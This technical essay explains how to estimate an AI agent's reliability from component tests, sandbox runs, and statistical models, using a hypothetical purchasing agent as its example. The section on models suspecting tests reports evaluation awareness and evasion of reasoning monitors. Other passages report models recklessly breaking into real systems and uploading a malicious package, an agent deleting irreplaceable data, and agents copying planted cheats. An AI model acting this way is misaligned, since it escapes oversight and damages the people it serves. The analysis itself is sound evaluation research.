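The parameter δ does not appear in the component terms. If δ is independent of the component reliabilities in the prior, component tests alone leave the assessor's distribution for δ unchanged. Component tests do set a ceiling, because the agent's reliability cannot exceed R_1R_2R_3 in this model. If the company tested each part a million times, it would know that ceiling almost exactly but still not know how far below it the agent's reliability is.

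Once there are sandbox runs, the component results help divide the failures between ordinary component failures and δ, but they barely change the total. The table shows how the combined estimate depends on the prior for δ, with uniform priors on the three components.

| Prior for δ | Mean δ before the tests | Mean δ after the tests | Mean reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
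| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.91 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

With the uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the agent's reliability runs from 0.74 to 0.91. The 60 sandbox runs alone, with a uniform prior on the whole agent's reliability, give the same mean and an interval from 0.74 to 0.92. Including the 1,200 component tests lowers the upper end of the interval by about one percentage point.

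With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the estimate looks much better, but only because the assessor has already assumed that integration-only failures are rare. Someone who started with a uniform prior would need 98 runs without such a failure to arrive at Beta(1, 99). The company has run the assembled agent only 80 times, and 13 of those runs failed. An analyst who simply multiplies component reliabilities leaves δ out of the model, which is the same as being certain that it is zero.

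The estimate of 0.10 also includes every other error in the equation. Rescoring the retrieval tests by a stricter standard, as in the earlier example, would reduce δ to less than 0.01 without any change to the agent. Differences between the component-test requests and the sandbox requests would have a similar effect. Components can also correct each other's mistakes, as when the planning component detects a wrong record and searches again. That could make the agent more reliable than the product, and δ would then be negative.

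Transcripts provide a more direct estimate of δ. Suppose reviewers find that a component failed by its own standard in four of the nine failed runs and that the other five failures were integration-only. Every component then worked in 56 runs, of which five failed, so the estimate of δ is 5/56, or about 9%. The 95% confidence interval is still wide, roughly 3% to 20%, because classifying the failures doesn't enlarge the sample.

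Developers can also use the δ term to decide what to work on. If δ really is 0.10, perfect retrieval, planning and tool use would raise the agent's reliability only from 0.85 to 0.90.

### Failure modes that nobody has seen yet

The nine sandbox failures also contain some information about failure modes that have not yet occurred. Suppose they belong to five modes, one seen four times, one seen twice and three seen once each. Modes seen only once suggest that there are others of similar rarity that the test happened to miss. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this idea into a number. If n_1 modes appeared exactly once in N runs, then

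probability that the next run shows a new mode ≈ n_1 / N

For the purchasing agent this is 3/60, or 5% per run.

To see why it works, let q_i be the probability that mode i occurs in a run. The chance that the mode stays hidden for N runs and then appears in the next is q_i(1 − q_i)^N. The chance that it appears exactly once in N runs is N · q_i(1 − q_i)^(N−1). Dividing the second expression by N approximately gives the first, and the same holds for the sums over all modes, so the method doesn't require knowing how many modes exist or how common each one is.

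This result raises the projected failure rate from 3% to 7%. The earlier projection assumed that the developers' fixes would prevent 80% of known failures, and it left out unseen failure modes. New modes appear at a rate of 5% per run, so the same formula adds 0.8 × 5%, or 4 percentage points. At a 7% failure rate, the probability of four or more failures in 20 pilot runs is about 5%, compared with 0.3% at the original 3%. The pilot result still looks poor, but unseen failure modes could explain part of it.

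The estimate assumes that the runs are independent draws from the same mix of requests and that the agent does not change between them. If developers fix each failure mode as soon as it appears, no mode can occur twice, so the number of modes seen once will be too high. If several modes can occur in one run, the formula estimates the expected number of new modes in that run, not the probability of seeing one.

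Reviewers must also agree on what counts as a separate mode. The estimate would be 15% if they described each of the nine failures as unique, and zero if they filed all nine under "wrong order". The company should therefore set the categories before anyone reads the transcripts. Even with settled categories, three is a small count, and treating it as Poisson gives a rough 95% range of 1% to 15%.

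The estimate also does not cover conditions that the sandbox never creates. If the agent never saw another agent's accepted shortcut in the sandbox, the 5% does not reflect what it would do after seeing one. A minor formatting error also counts as much toward the 5% as a payment to the wrong supplier.

### How staged testing can recover some of the inference

A defender of staged testing can reply that engineers have always known that components interact and design systems to limit the interactions. The purchasing agent's retrieval step could pass the planning step a fixed form with the supplier's number, the price, the unit, the currency and the date of the price list. Software could reject any form with a missing field or an old date. Testers could then use the same kind of form in the planning step's component test, which would make the test better evidence of how that step behaves in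 service. The form would also prevent the confusion between boxes and single items.

Such controls have to be in the right place. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of protecting the user's restrictions. The first derived a list of permitted actions from the original request, kept it outside the chain of agents and checked every tool call against it. This reduced unauthorised actions with all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed the list from agent to agent and let each agent narrow it but not widen it. This eliminated unauthorised actions, but the agents narrowed the list so much that completion fell by up to 36.3 points. A company that measured only unauthorised actions would have chosen the second method and missed the fall in completion.

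Free-text handoffs need a different approach, such as fault injection, which Richard and colleagues suggest. Testers insert an error at a handoff and watch whether the next agent catches it or passes it on. They can alter a correct message from an earlier run to match one of the 14 failure modes in the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, or replay a real failure.

Fault injection reduces the number of runs needed to test rare combinations. Suppose retrieval passes on an outdated price list in 4% of logged runs, which its own test doesn't count as a failure. Testers insert an outdated list 100 times, and the agent places a wrong order in 60 of those runs. This fault contributes 0.04 × 0.60, or 2.4 percentage points, to δ. Without injection, testers would need about 2,500 runs to see 100 outdated lists. If the faults rarely coincide, the company can add up these products for every fault it has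 studied. The sum is a minimum for δ because it covers only the faults that someone thought to inject.

Inserted faults may also be less persuasive than real ones. When Vaid planted cheats in the shared record, agents copied those written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A team that relied on hand-written errors might conclude that its agents resist bad messages, when they resist only messages that don't sound like another agent. Replaying real failures is safer when the team has them.

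The company could also estimate δ from its earlier agents. If it had recorded component results and full runs for each one, it could use the average and spread of their δ values as a prior for the new agent. Suppose the average was 5% and the standard deviation about 5 percentage points, which corresponds to Beta(1, 19). The combined reliability estimate would then be 0.87, and others could check the records used to set the prior.

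The earlier agents would have to resemble the new one closely. Xu and colleagues found that the rate of unauthorised actions in three-level hierarchies ranged from 1% to 33.5% depending on the model, even with the same tasks, tools and arrangement. A record from one model may therefore predict δ poorly after the company switches to another, even if every handoff stays the same.

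## From short or simple evaluations to real work

So far the company has tested its purchasing agent on single requests that people wrote or selected. In service, the agent may receive longer jobs, a different mix of requests, and requests that staff have phrased badly. It may also have accumulated months of its own notes. Each difference requires its own extrapolation, and more test runs help with only some of them.

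### From steps to tasks

The earlier formula for completing a run of independent demands also applies to the steps of a single task, if the steps are independent and one wrong step ruins the task. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the task length H at which the success rate falls to s:

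H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% step accuracy, an agent's success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time, so with 99.5% step accuracy it reaches 138 steps.

Uncertainty about p compounds too. The purchasing agent's retrieval step failed 4 of 400 tests, so its success rate is 99%, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.5% to 99.7%. A task made of 100 such steps would succeed between 8% and 76% of the time. More tests of the step would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether the formula applies, because it assumes that step accuracy never changes and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

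Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The team then rewrote the conversation history to find out why. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which suggests that a long context by itself lowers accuracy. Putting wrong totals in the history lowered accuracy further, and it fell more as the number of wrong totals rose. The researchers set the error rate themselves, so this is good evidence that a model's earlier mistakes can cause later ones. But models that reasoned at length before answering did not show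 this effect of earlier mistakes, even in 2025, so it may matter less for current agents.

Real tasks give an agent more chances to recover from mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run and, outside science, judged every step. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. This rate differed greatly between the two main kinds of work.

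| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

The software-engineering column shows how far the simple formula can miss. An agent with those error rates gets just under 5% of its steps wrong in the long run. If the errors were independent, a run of 28 steps, the average length in that group, would contain no mistake 25% of the time. Because errors cluster, the figure is about 43%. If the agent also solves 72% of the tasks on which it slips, its success rate could be as high as 84%. (It would be lower in practice, since about 43% of failed runs in the study had no single mistake that decided them.)

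Rahman and colleagues conclude that one wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Unlike Sinha's team, they did not insert the errors themselves, so part of that ratio may reflect hard tasks, on which agents make more mistakes at every step.

They attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. A coding agent can learn from a failing test or an error message that something is wrong, even if it missed the mistake in its own reasoning. The purchasing agent would often get no such message, because ordering software will accept an order for the wrong item. Feedback also helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted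 on it. Their sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

### The half-life model

Steps are an awkward unit because developers can divide the same task in many ways. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses human working time instead. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and recorded how long each task takes people. For each model, they estimated the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

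Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a constant rate of failure per minute of human work. If T is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. If T is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate q is T · ln(q)/ln(0.5), which is about a third of T for 80% and a seventieth for 99%. Ord explained this by describing a long task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. This is the same reasoning as the p^n formula, but it doesn't require defining a step.

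Ord's curve fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, though he did not compare them formally. It fit the 80% horizons less well. It predicts that they are about a third as long as the 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them to be between a sixth and a quarter as long.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve,

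S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

which has a constant hazard if the shape parameter κ is 1 and a falling hazard if κ is below 1. He found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this as evidence against his earlier hypothesis. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well as the Weibull. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives its horizon for success rate q as h(1/q − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness.

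The choice of curve matters most at the success rates that companies need. The table applies the three formulas to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |

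The last two curves agree on the four-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord puts the difference at a factor of twenty. Many more short tasks with very high success rates would help researchers choose between the curves. Kwa and colleagues considered their data too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

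A value of κ below 1 can mean that an agent's hazard falls as it gets further into a task, but it can also come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half 180 minutes, with a constant hazard in each. Average success is 46% on one-hour tasks and 32% on two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard matched to the one-hour result would predict only 21% on two-hour tasks. Average success falls more slowly than that because the easier tasks make up more of the successes at longer lengths, even though the hazard within each task stays constant.

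Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's kind of curve cannot rule out a hazard that rises during a task, however much data goes into it. More tasks with one run each would therefore not settle the question, but repeated runs of the same task can help. If every task has its own constant hazard, two separate runs of a one-hour task should both succeed exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task. In the example above, both figures are 32%. The single long run should succeed more often than the two short runs if the hazard falls during a task, because its second hour is safer than its first, and less often if the hazard rises.

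In METR's run-by-run records, Ruiqi Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and found signs of a rising one for the five strongest models in the older data release. Results from the newer release were mixed and depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. The conclusions also depend on a long task behaving like a longer version of a short one. The results would look the same if difficulty for the agent grew faster than human working time.

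For the purchasing agent, the practical alternative is to test longer jobs directly. The company could build orders of one, two, four and eight items from the same requests and run each order several times. Multiplying the sandbox reliability of 0.85 across eight items gives a success rate of 27% for the whole order. The actual rate could be higher if the agent notices and corrects mistakes, or lower if a wrong supplier chosen for the first item carries over to the other seven.

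### From one mix of demands to another

A change in the mix of requests is easier to handle. The weighted sum from the first section also works with kinds of demand in place of single demands. With p_k for the share of kind k in use and θ_k for the agent's failure probability on that kind, it becomes

Σ p_k θ_k

Suppose an agent fails on 1% of easy demands and 20% of hard ones. If the test mix is 80% easy and 20% hard, it fails 4.8% of its tests (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%). If only 40% of demands in real use are easy and the rest are hard, the same agent fails on 12.4% of them (0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20%).

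A shift in the mix of requests could explain the purchasing agent's worse results in the pilot. Suppose that 12 of the 60 sandbox requests were non-standard, and the agent failed six of those (50%) and three of the 48 routine ones (6.25%). If six of the 20 pilot requests were non-standard, the formula predicts 3.9 failures, close to the four that occurred. A company that had logged the type of each request could check this before discounting its sandbox results.

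Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when the tests contain few of the demands that matter most. With 400 easy and 100 hard tests, the estimate of 12.4% has a 95% margin of about 4.7 percentage points, the same as 187 tests drawn at random from real use would give. A larger sample fixes this, especially if the extra tests are hard. Keeping the total at 500 but using about 430 hard and 70 easy tests would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points.

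Reweighting can't account for a kind of demand that nobody has tested, because its θ_k is unknown. Suppose 10% of requests in service are for repair contracts, which never appeared in a test, and the other 90% have a combined failure rate of 12.4%. The overall failure probability is then between 11.2%, if the agent never fails on repair contracts, and 21.2%, if it always does. More tests of the other kinds would not narrow this ten-point range, however many were run, but 50 tests of repair contracts would narrow it considerably.

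A category can also cover different requests in testing and in service. "Non-standard" requests might mean missing product codes in the sandbox and disputed invoices in service, with very different failure rates. The company also has to know what share of real requests falls into each category. These shares can change, since staff may well send harder requests once they trust the agent. In the easy-and-hard example, each percentage point of demand that moves from easy to hard adds 0.19 percentage points to the failure rate.

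### The same task in other words and on other days

Even when the kind of task stays the same, its wording and surroundings vary. Rabanser and colleagues tested the effects of three changes separately. They paraphrased each task's instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and altered the names and formats of the data. They measured robustness to each change as accuracy under that change divided by ordinary accuracy. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but some lost much more when only the wording changed. If the purchasing agent kept 90% of its accuracy when staff wrote requests in their own words, its success rate would fall from 85% to about 77%.

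Even the newest models were only modestly consistent across identical runs. The team gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs have the same result and 0 if they split evenly. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

Some of this inconsistency comes from vague instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. In a separate test with three runs per task, it solved 45% of tasks every time. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success raised that to 58%. A developer who writes sandbox requests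 knows what counts as success and will tend to include it, so an agent can look more consistent in a sandbox than it will be with ordinary staff.

Rabanser's team also examined predictability, or whether an agent's stated confidence helps users anticipate failures. Calibration has improved in recent models, so their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's general assistant tasks. A company that wants to send only doubtful orders to a reviewer needs discrimination. An agent that reports 85% confidence in every order and gets 85% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the company choose which orders to review.

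A larger sample helps measure these properties if it includes real users' wording and repeated runs. Running the developers' original requests another thousand times would not show whether the agent handles other people's phrasing well.

### From benchmarks to paid work

The best models now solve nearly all of some very hard benchmarks but still fall short on most paid projects. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores on that index of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Claude Fable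 5.2.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 41.3% |

These percentages measure different things. A FrontierMath problem states everything the solver needs and has one answer that a program can check. A freelance project comes with a client's brief and files, and the agent has to work out what the client wants and deliver a finished product. The pass marks also differ, since a freelance result slightly worse than a professional's counts as a failure, though some clients might be happy to use it.

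GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was 2.4% on the mathematics problems and about 79% on the projects in the index, a gap of 77 percentage points. Near-perfect results on hard problems therefore put no useful lower limit on success elsewhere. Testing more mathematics problems would make the first figure more precise but would not help estimate the second. The gap is also not a general discount for real work, because no formula converts one score into the other and the index is itself a selection of projects that may not resemble a particular company's work.

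A test inside a working organisation supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

Ord lists some features of METR's tasks that ordinary work often lacks. A program could score every task, no other agents were involved, and resources were plentiful. Automatic scoring may miss failures that an employer would care about. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In one, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. A company that uses a benchmark's pass rate accepts the benchmark's definition of failure, which may not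 cover such actions.

A public benchmark can help the company choose a model to try for the purchasing agent, but the company has to use its own orders to estimate how reliably the agent will handle them.

### When a model suspects a test

The methods so far assume that a model responds to a request the same way whether it comes from a tester or a customer. That may be false if the model can distinguish the two. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs than in earlier models that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

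A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so testers have to compare runs with and without signs of recognition. Suppose the purchasing agent's reasoning mentions a possible test in 30 of its 60 sandbox runs, and it fails two of those runs and seven of the other 30. If the agent never suspects a test in service, the relevant failure rate would be closer to 7/30, or 23%, than to the overall 15%. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. More runs would show whether the difference is real, but not what causes it, because the requests that look artificial may also be the easy ones. Nor would more runs reveal recognition that doesn't appear in the agent's written reasoning.

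Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly.

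These incidents suggest that a model may take risks it would otherwise avoid if it believes its actions have no consequences. If the purchasing agent came across an odd-looking supplier page during real work and took it for a test, it might place an order it would have questioned had it believed the page was real. The more common worry is that models behave better when they think someone is watching, so a test could make a model look either more or less reliable than it is.

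Running more of the same tests doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in tests. Testers can make tests harder to tell apart from real use by replaying real requests in a copy of the company's software, with the same tools and the same amount of irrelevant detail. They can also measure behaviour in real use directly by having people check a random sample of completed orders.

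### Memory that outlasts the test

An agent that stores notes between tasks changes as people use it, even if the developers leave the model, prompt and tools alone. Richard and colleagues point out that such an agent is no longer the system the testers examined, so test evidence can go out of date without any announced update.

Suppose the purchasing agent begins with an empty memory and fails on 15% of requests. In its second month, after handling an unusual order, it stores a note that a certain supplier sells by the box, when the supplier actually sells single items. If that supplier accounts for 5% of orders and the agent now gets all of them wrong, the overall failure rate rises to 0.95 × 15% + 5%, or about 19%. Those failures have a single cause and will continue until someone deletes the note. Useful notes, such as the correct unit or a buyer's usual delivery address, can lower the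 failure rate.

Running 6,000 sandbox tests before release instead of 60 would give a very precise failure rate for an agent with an empty memory, but it wouldn't measure the note's effect. The company could learn more by copying the agent's current memory into the sandbox each month and repeating a fixed set of requests, some of them with an empty memory for comparison. If only the runs with the current memory get worse, the stored notes are the likely cause. If both sets of runs get worse, something else has changed, such as the supplier's website or the model behind the agent.

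The repeat tests must leave no trace in the agent's live memory, or they will change the agent. Richard and colleagues also recommend setting conditions under which evidence expires and making a named person responsible for what remains uncertain. For the purchasing agent, the company might have sandbox results expire after three months, or sooner if the agent has stored more than a set number of new notes.

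## How much testing of the complete system a claim needs

If the company gives its earlier results little or no weight, it has to support its claim with runs of the complete, current agent. A stronger claim needs more runs. Suppose the developers have rebuilt the purchasing agent since the pilot and now want to claim that it fails on fewer than 1% of requests.

### Testing without a failure

To support the claim that the failure probability p is below a limit b with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that an agent exactly at the limit would complete all n independent demands at most 5% of the time:

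(1 − b)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − b)

An agent worse than the limit would pass even less often. The last column of the table assumes that the company's staff submit 25 requests each working day.

| Claimed limit on failure probability | Demands needed, all successful | Working days at 25 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 120 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 1,200 |

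For small limits, ln(1 − b) is close to −b, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/b. Similarly, if n demands produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. A pilot of 20 requests with no failures would therefore have given 95% confidence only that the agent fails on less than about 15% of requests (13.9% by the exact formula).

An agent needs a failure probability well below the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability were 0.5%, half the limit, it would complete 299 requests without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time. The company can instead plan a longer test that allows one failure in 473 requests or two in 628. An agent that fails on 0.5% of requests would pass these tests 32% and 39% of the time, respectively. The company has to choose the plan before it starts, because extending a test after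 a failure changes the test's error rate.

These numbers also hold only if testers recognise every failure. If they notice only 80% of wrong orders, 299 apparently clean runs support a limit of about 1.25%, not 1%. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, no number of runs will put a limit on how often it happens.

Some methods appear to need fewer checks. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026), a system answers each question several times, and a person checks the most frequent answer on 50 to 100 questions. The "reliability level" is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number of questions. With 48 correct out of 50, it is 48/51, or 94.1%, whereas the 95% lower confidence bound from the same counts is 87.9%. Averaged over many batches of questions, the reliability level is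 slightly below the true success rate, but in any one batch it can easily be higher than the true rate. It also describes the most frequent of several answers, so it doesn't apply to an agent that places an order on its first attempt.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

A claim of 1% is modest by the standards of safety engineering. The best-known requirement for airliners is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that this is not unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that a system meets the requirement.

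They consider a system that has run for a time t_0 without failing, and an assessor with no other information. Under a prior chosen to represent that ignorance, the probability that the system runs for a further time t without failing is

t_0 / (t_0 + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has an even chance of running that long again without failing. To claim an even chance of 10^9 hours without a failure, an assessor would first have to watch the system run for 10^9 hours, more than 100,000 years, without one.

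Other evidence strengthens a claim only modestly. If a development method has produced an adequate system in all n of its past uses, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten uses. Littlewood and Strigini also examine reliability growth models, redundancy and formal proof. They conclude that combining all this evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but none close to 10^−9.

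*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion from classical test statistics. A system with a failure probability of 10^−9 on a ten-hour mission fails about once in 10^10 hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of over a million years for one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Reliability growth models did not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends from six experimental programs and found that discovering the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

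They make one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. An AI agent that handles separate requests is more like these systems than like a flight-control computer, because a company can run many copies at once. Testing it would still require thousands of different, realistic requests and a dependable way to check each result.

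Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, about 20 years after their original article. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test software and the oracle then limited what the tests could show. They also clarified that, in the original article, they had meant that the lowest failure probability anyone can support depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. A common misreading was that no one could ever support a probability below 10^−4 or 10^−5.

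The 2011 article describes two opposite responses to the original argument. Some engineers concluded that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Others used the argument to defend certification rules that require good practice but no figures. Littlewood and Strigini reject both responses, arguing that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful because people can then decide openly whether to accept the risk. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, takes a middle position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

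The argument applies to the purchasing agent's rare and costly failures. To show that the agent pays a fraudulent supplier on fewer than one request in a million, the company would need about three million requests without such a payment. At 25 a day, that would take 480 years. A fixed spending limit or a second approval for new suppliers would protect the company much sooner.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

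An assessor with some evidence from earlier stages may not want to ignore it, but may be unable to defend a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief. The assessor states that belief, finds the prior least favourable to the claim among those consistent with it, and updates that prior with the test results. The resulting confidence is a minimum for anyone who shares the belief.

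Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that p is at most ε with probability θ. The claim is that p is below a larger limit b, and the agent then completes n demands without failing. The least favourable prior puts the favourable probability θ exactly at ε, where clean runs are least likely, and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where an agent that breaks the claim is most likely to pass. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence in the claim of at least

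θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

For a claim of 1%, let ε be 0.1%. The table shows how many clean runs bring the confidence to 95%.

| Prior probability that p is at most 0.1% | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

With a 90% prior belief, the company needs 83 runs instead of the 299 it would need without earlier evidence. With a 95% prior belief, it needs none, because it has assumed the conclusion before testing. With a 50% prior belief, the method requires slightly more runs than the classical test, which can happen because the two methods define confidence differently.

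The reduction in testing is legitimate only if the company can justify the 90%. By the formula for development methods, it could if its eight previous agents had all failed on at most 0.1% of requests and the new one is similar to them. Establishing that failure rate takes about 3,000 requests without a failure for each agent, or 24,000 in total. A company with years of service records may already have this data, but collecting it just to avoid 216 test runs would make no sense.

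The assessor's prior belief must also set a stricter limit on p than the claim does. If the assessor is 90% sure that p is at most 1%, and the claim is also 1%, the formula gives 90% confidence in the claim however many clean runs follow. This is because the least favourable prior puts the good and bad possibilities on either side of 1%, too close together for any test to distinguish.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general version of the problem. The assessor can assign probabilities to several ranges of p, and the target is the probability that the next m demands all succeed. In one example, showing a 99% probability that the next 46 demands all succeed requires 4,602 clean demands under a uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives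 to three ranges of p: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that matches those probabilities, the requirement rises to 46,861. The difference of more than 42,000 tests comes from the rest of the uniform prior's shape, which an assessor could rarely defend.

A single failure can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. If the assessor states only that p is probably at most ε, the least favourable prior can put all of that probability on a perfect system, which the failure rules out. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor avoids this by also stating how likely the system is to be very good but imperfect.

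*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may not be independent and prior evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can lower a conservative assessor's confidence in a system. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that each request to the purchasing agent independently has a 0.5% chance of failing. The only alternative is a 2% chance of failing, with tests so alike that the agent passes all of them or none. The chance of 300 failure-free runs is 22% in the first case and 98% in the second. After 300 such runs, the assessor should be only 67% sure of the first case.

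### Repeated runs on a few tasks

Repeating the same requests is the most common way for agent tests to lose their independence. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the resulting uncertainty into two parts. Let the test have M tasks with N runs of each. Let τ² be the variance of the true success probability from task to task, and v the average variance between runs of the same task. The variance of the average success rate is

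τ²/M + v/(MN)

More runs of the same tasks reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. Only more tasks reduce both.

The share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, r = τ²/(τ² + v), is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. Rearranging the formula shows that the MN runs are worth

MN / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent demands. If the company runs each of 60 requests ten times and r is 0.5, its 600 runs are worth 600/5.5, or about 109. Even an unlimited number of runs of those 60 requests would be worth no more than 60/0.5, or 120.

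| Design with 600 runs | Equivalent independent demands if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 60 requests, 10 runs each | 109 |
| 120 requests, 5 runs each | 200 |
| 300 requests, 2 runs each | 400 |
| 600 requests, 1 run each | 600 |

If all 600 runs of the 60 requests succeed, the company has no failures from which to estimate r. The 3/n rule with n = 600 would give an upper bound of 0.5%, which could be far too low. Counting each request once gives an upper bound of 4.9%, which holds however correlated the repeated runs are, as long as the requests are independent draws from real use.

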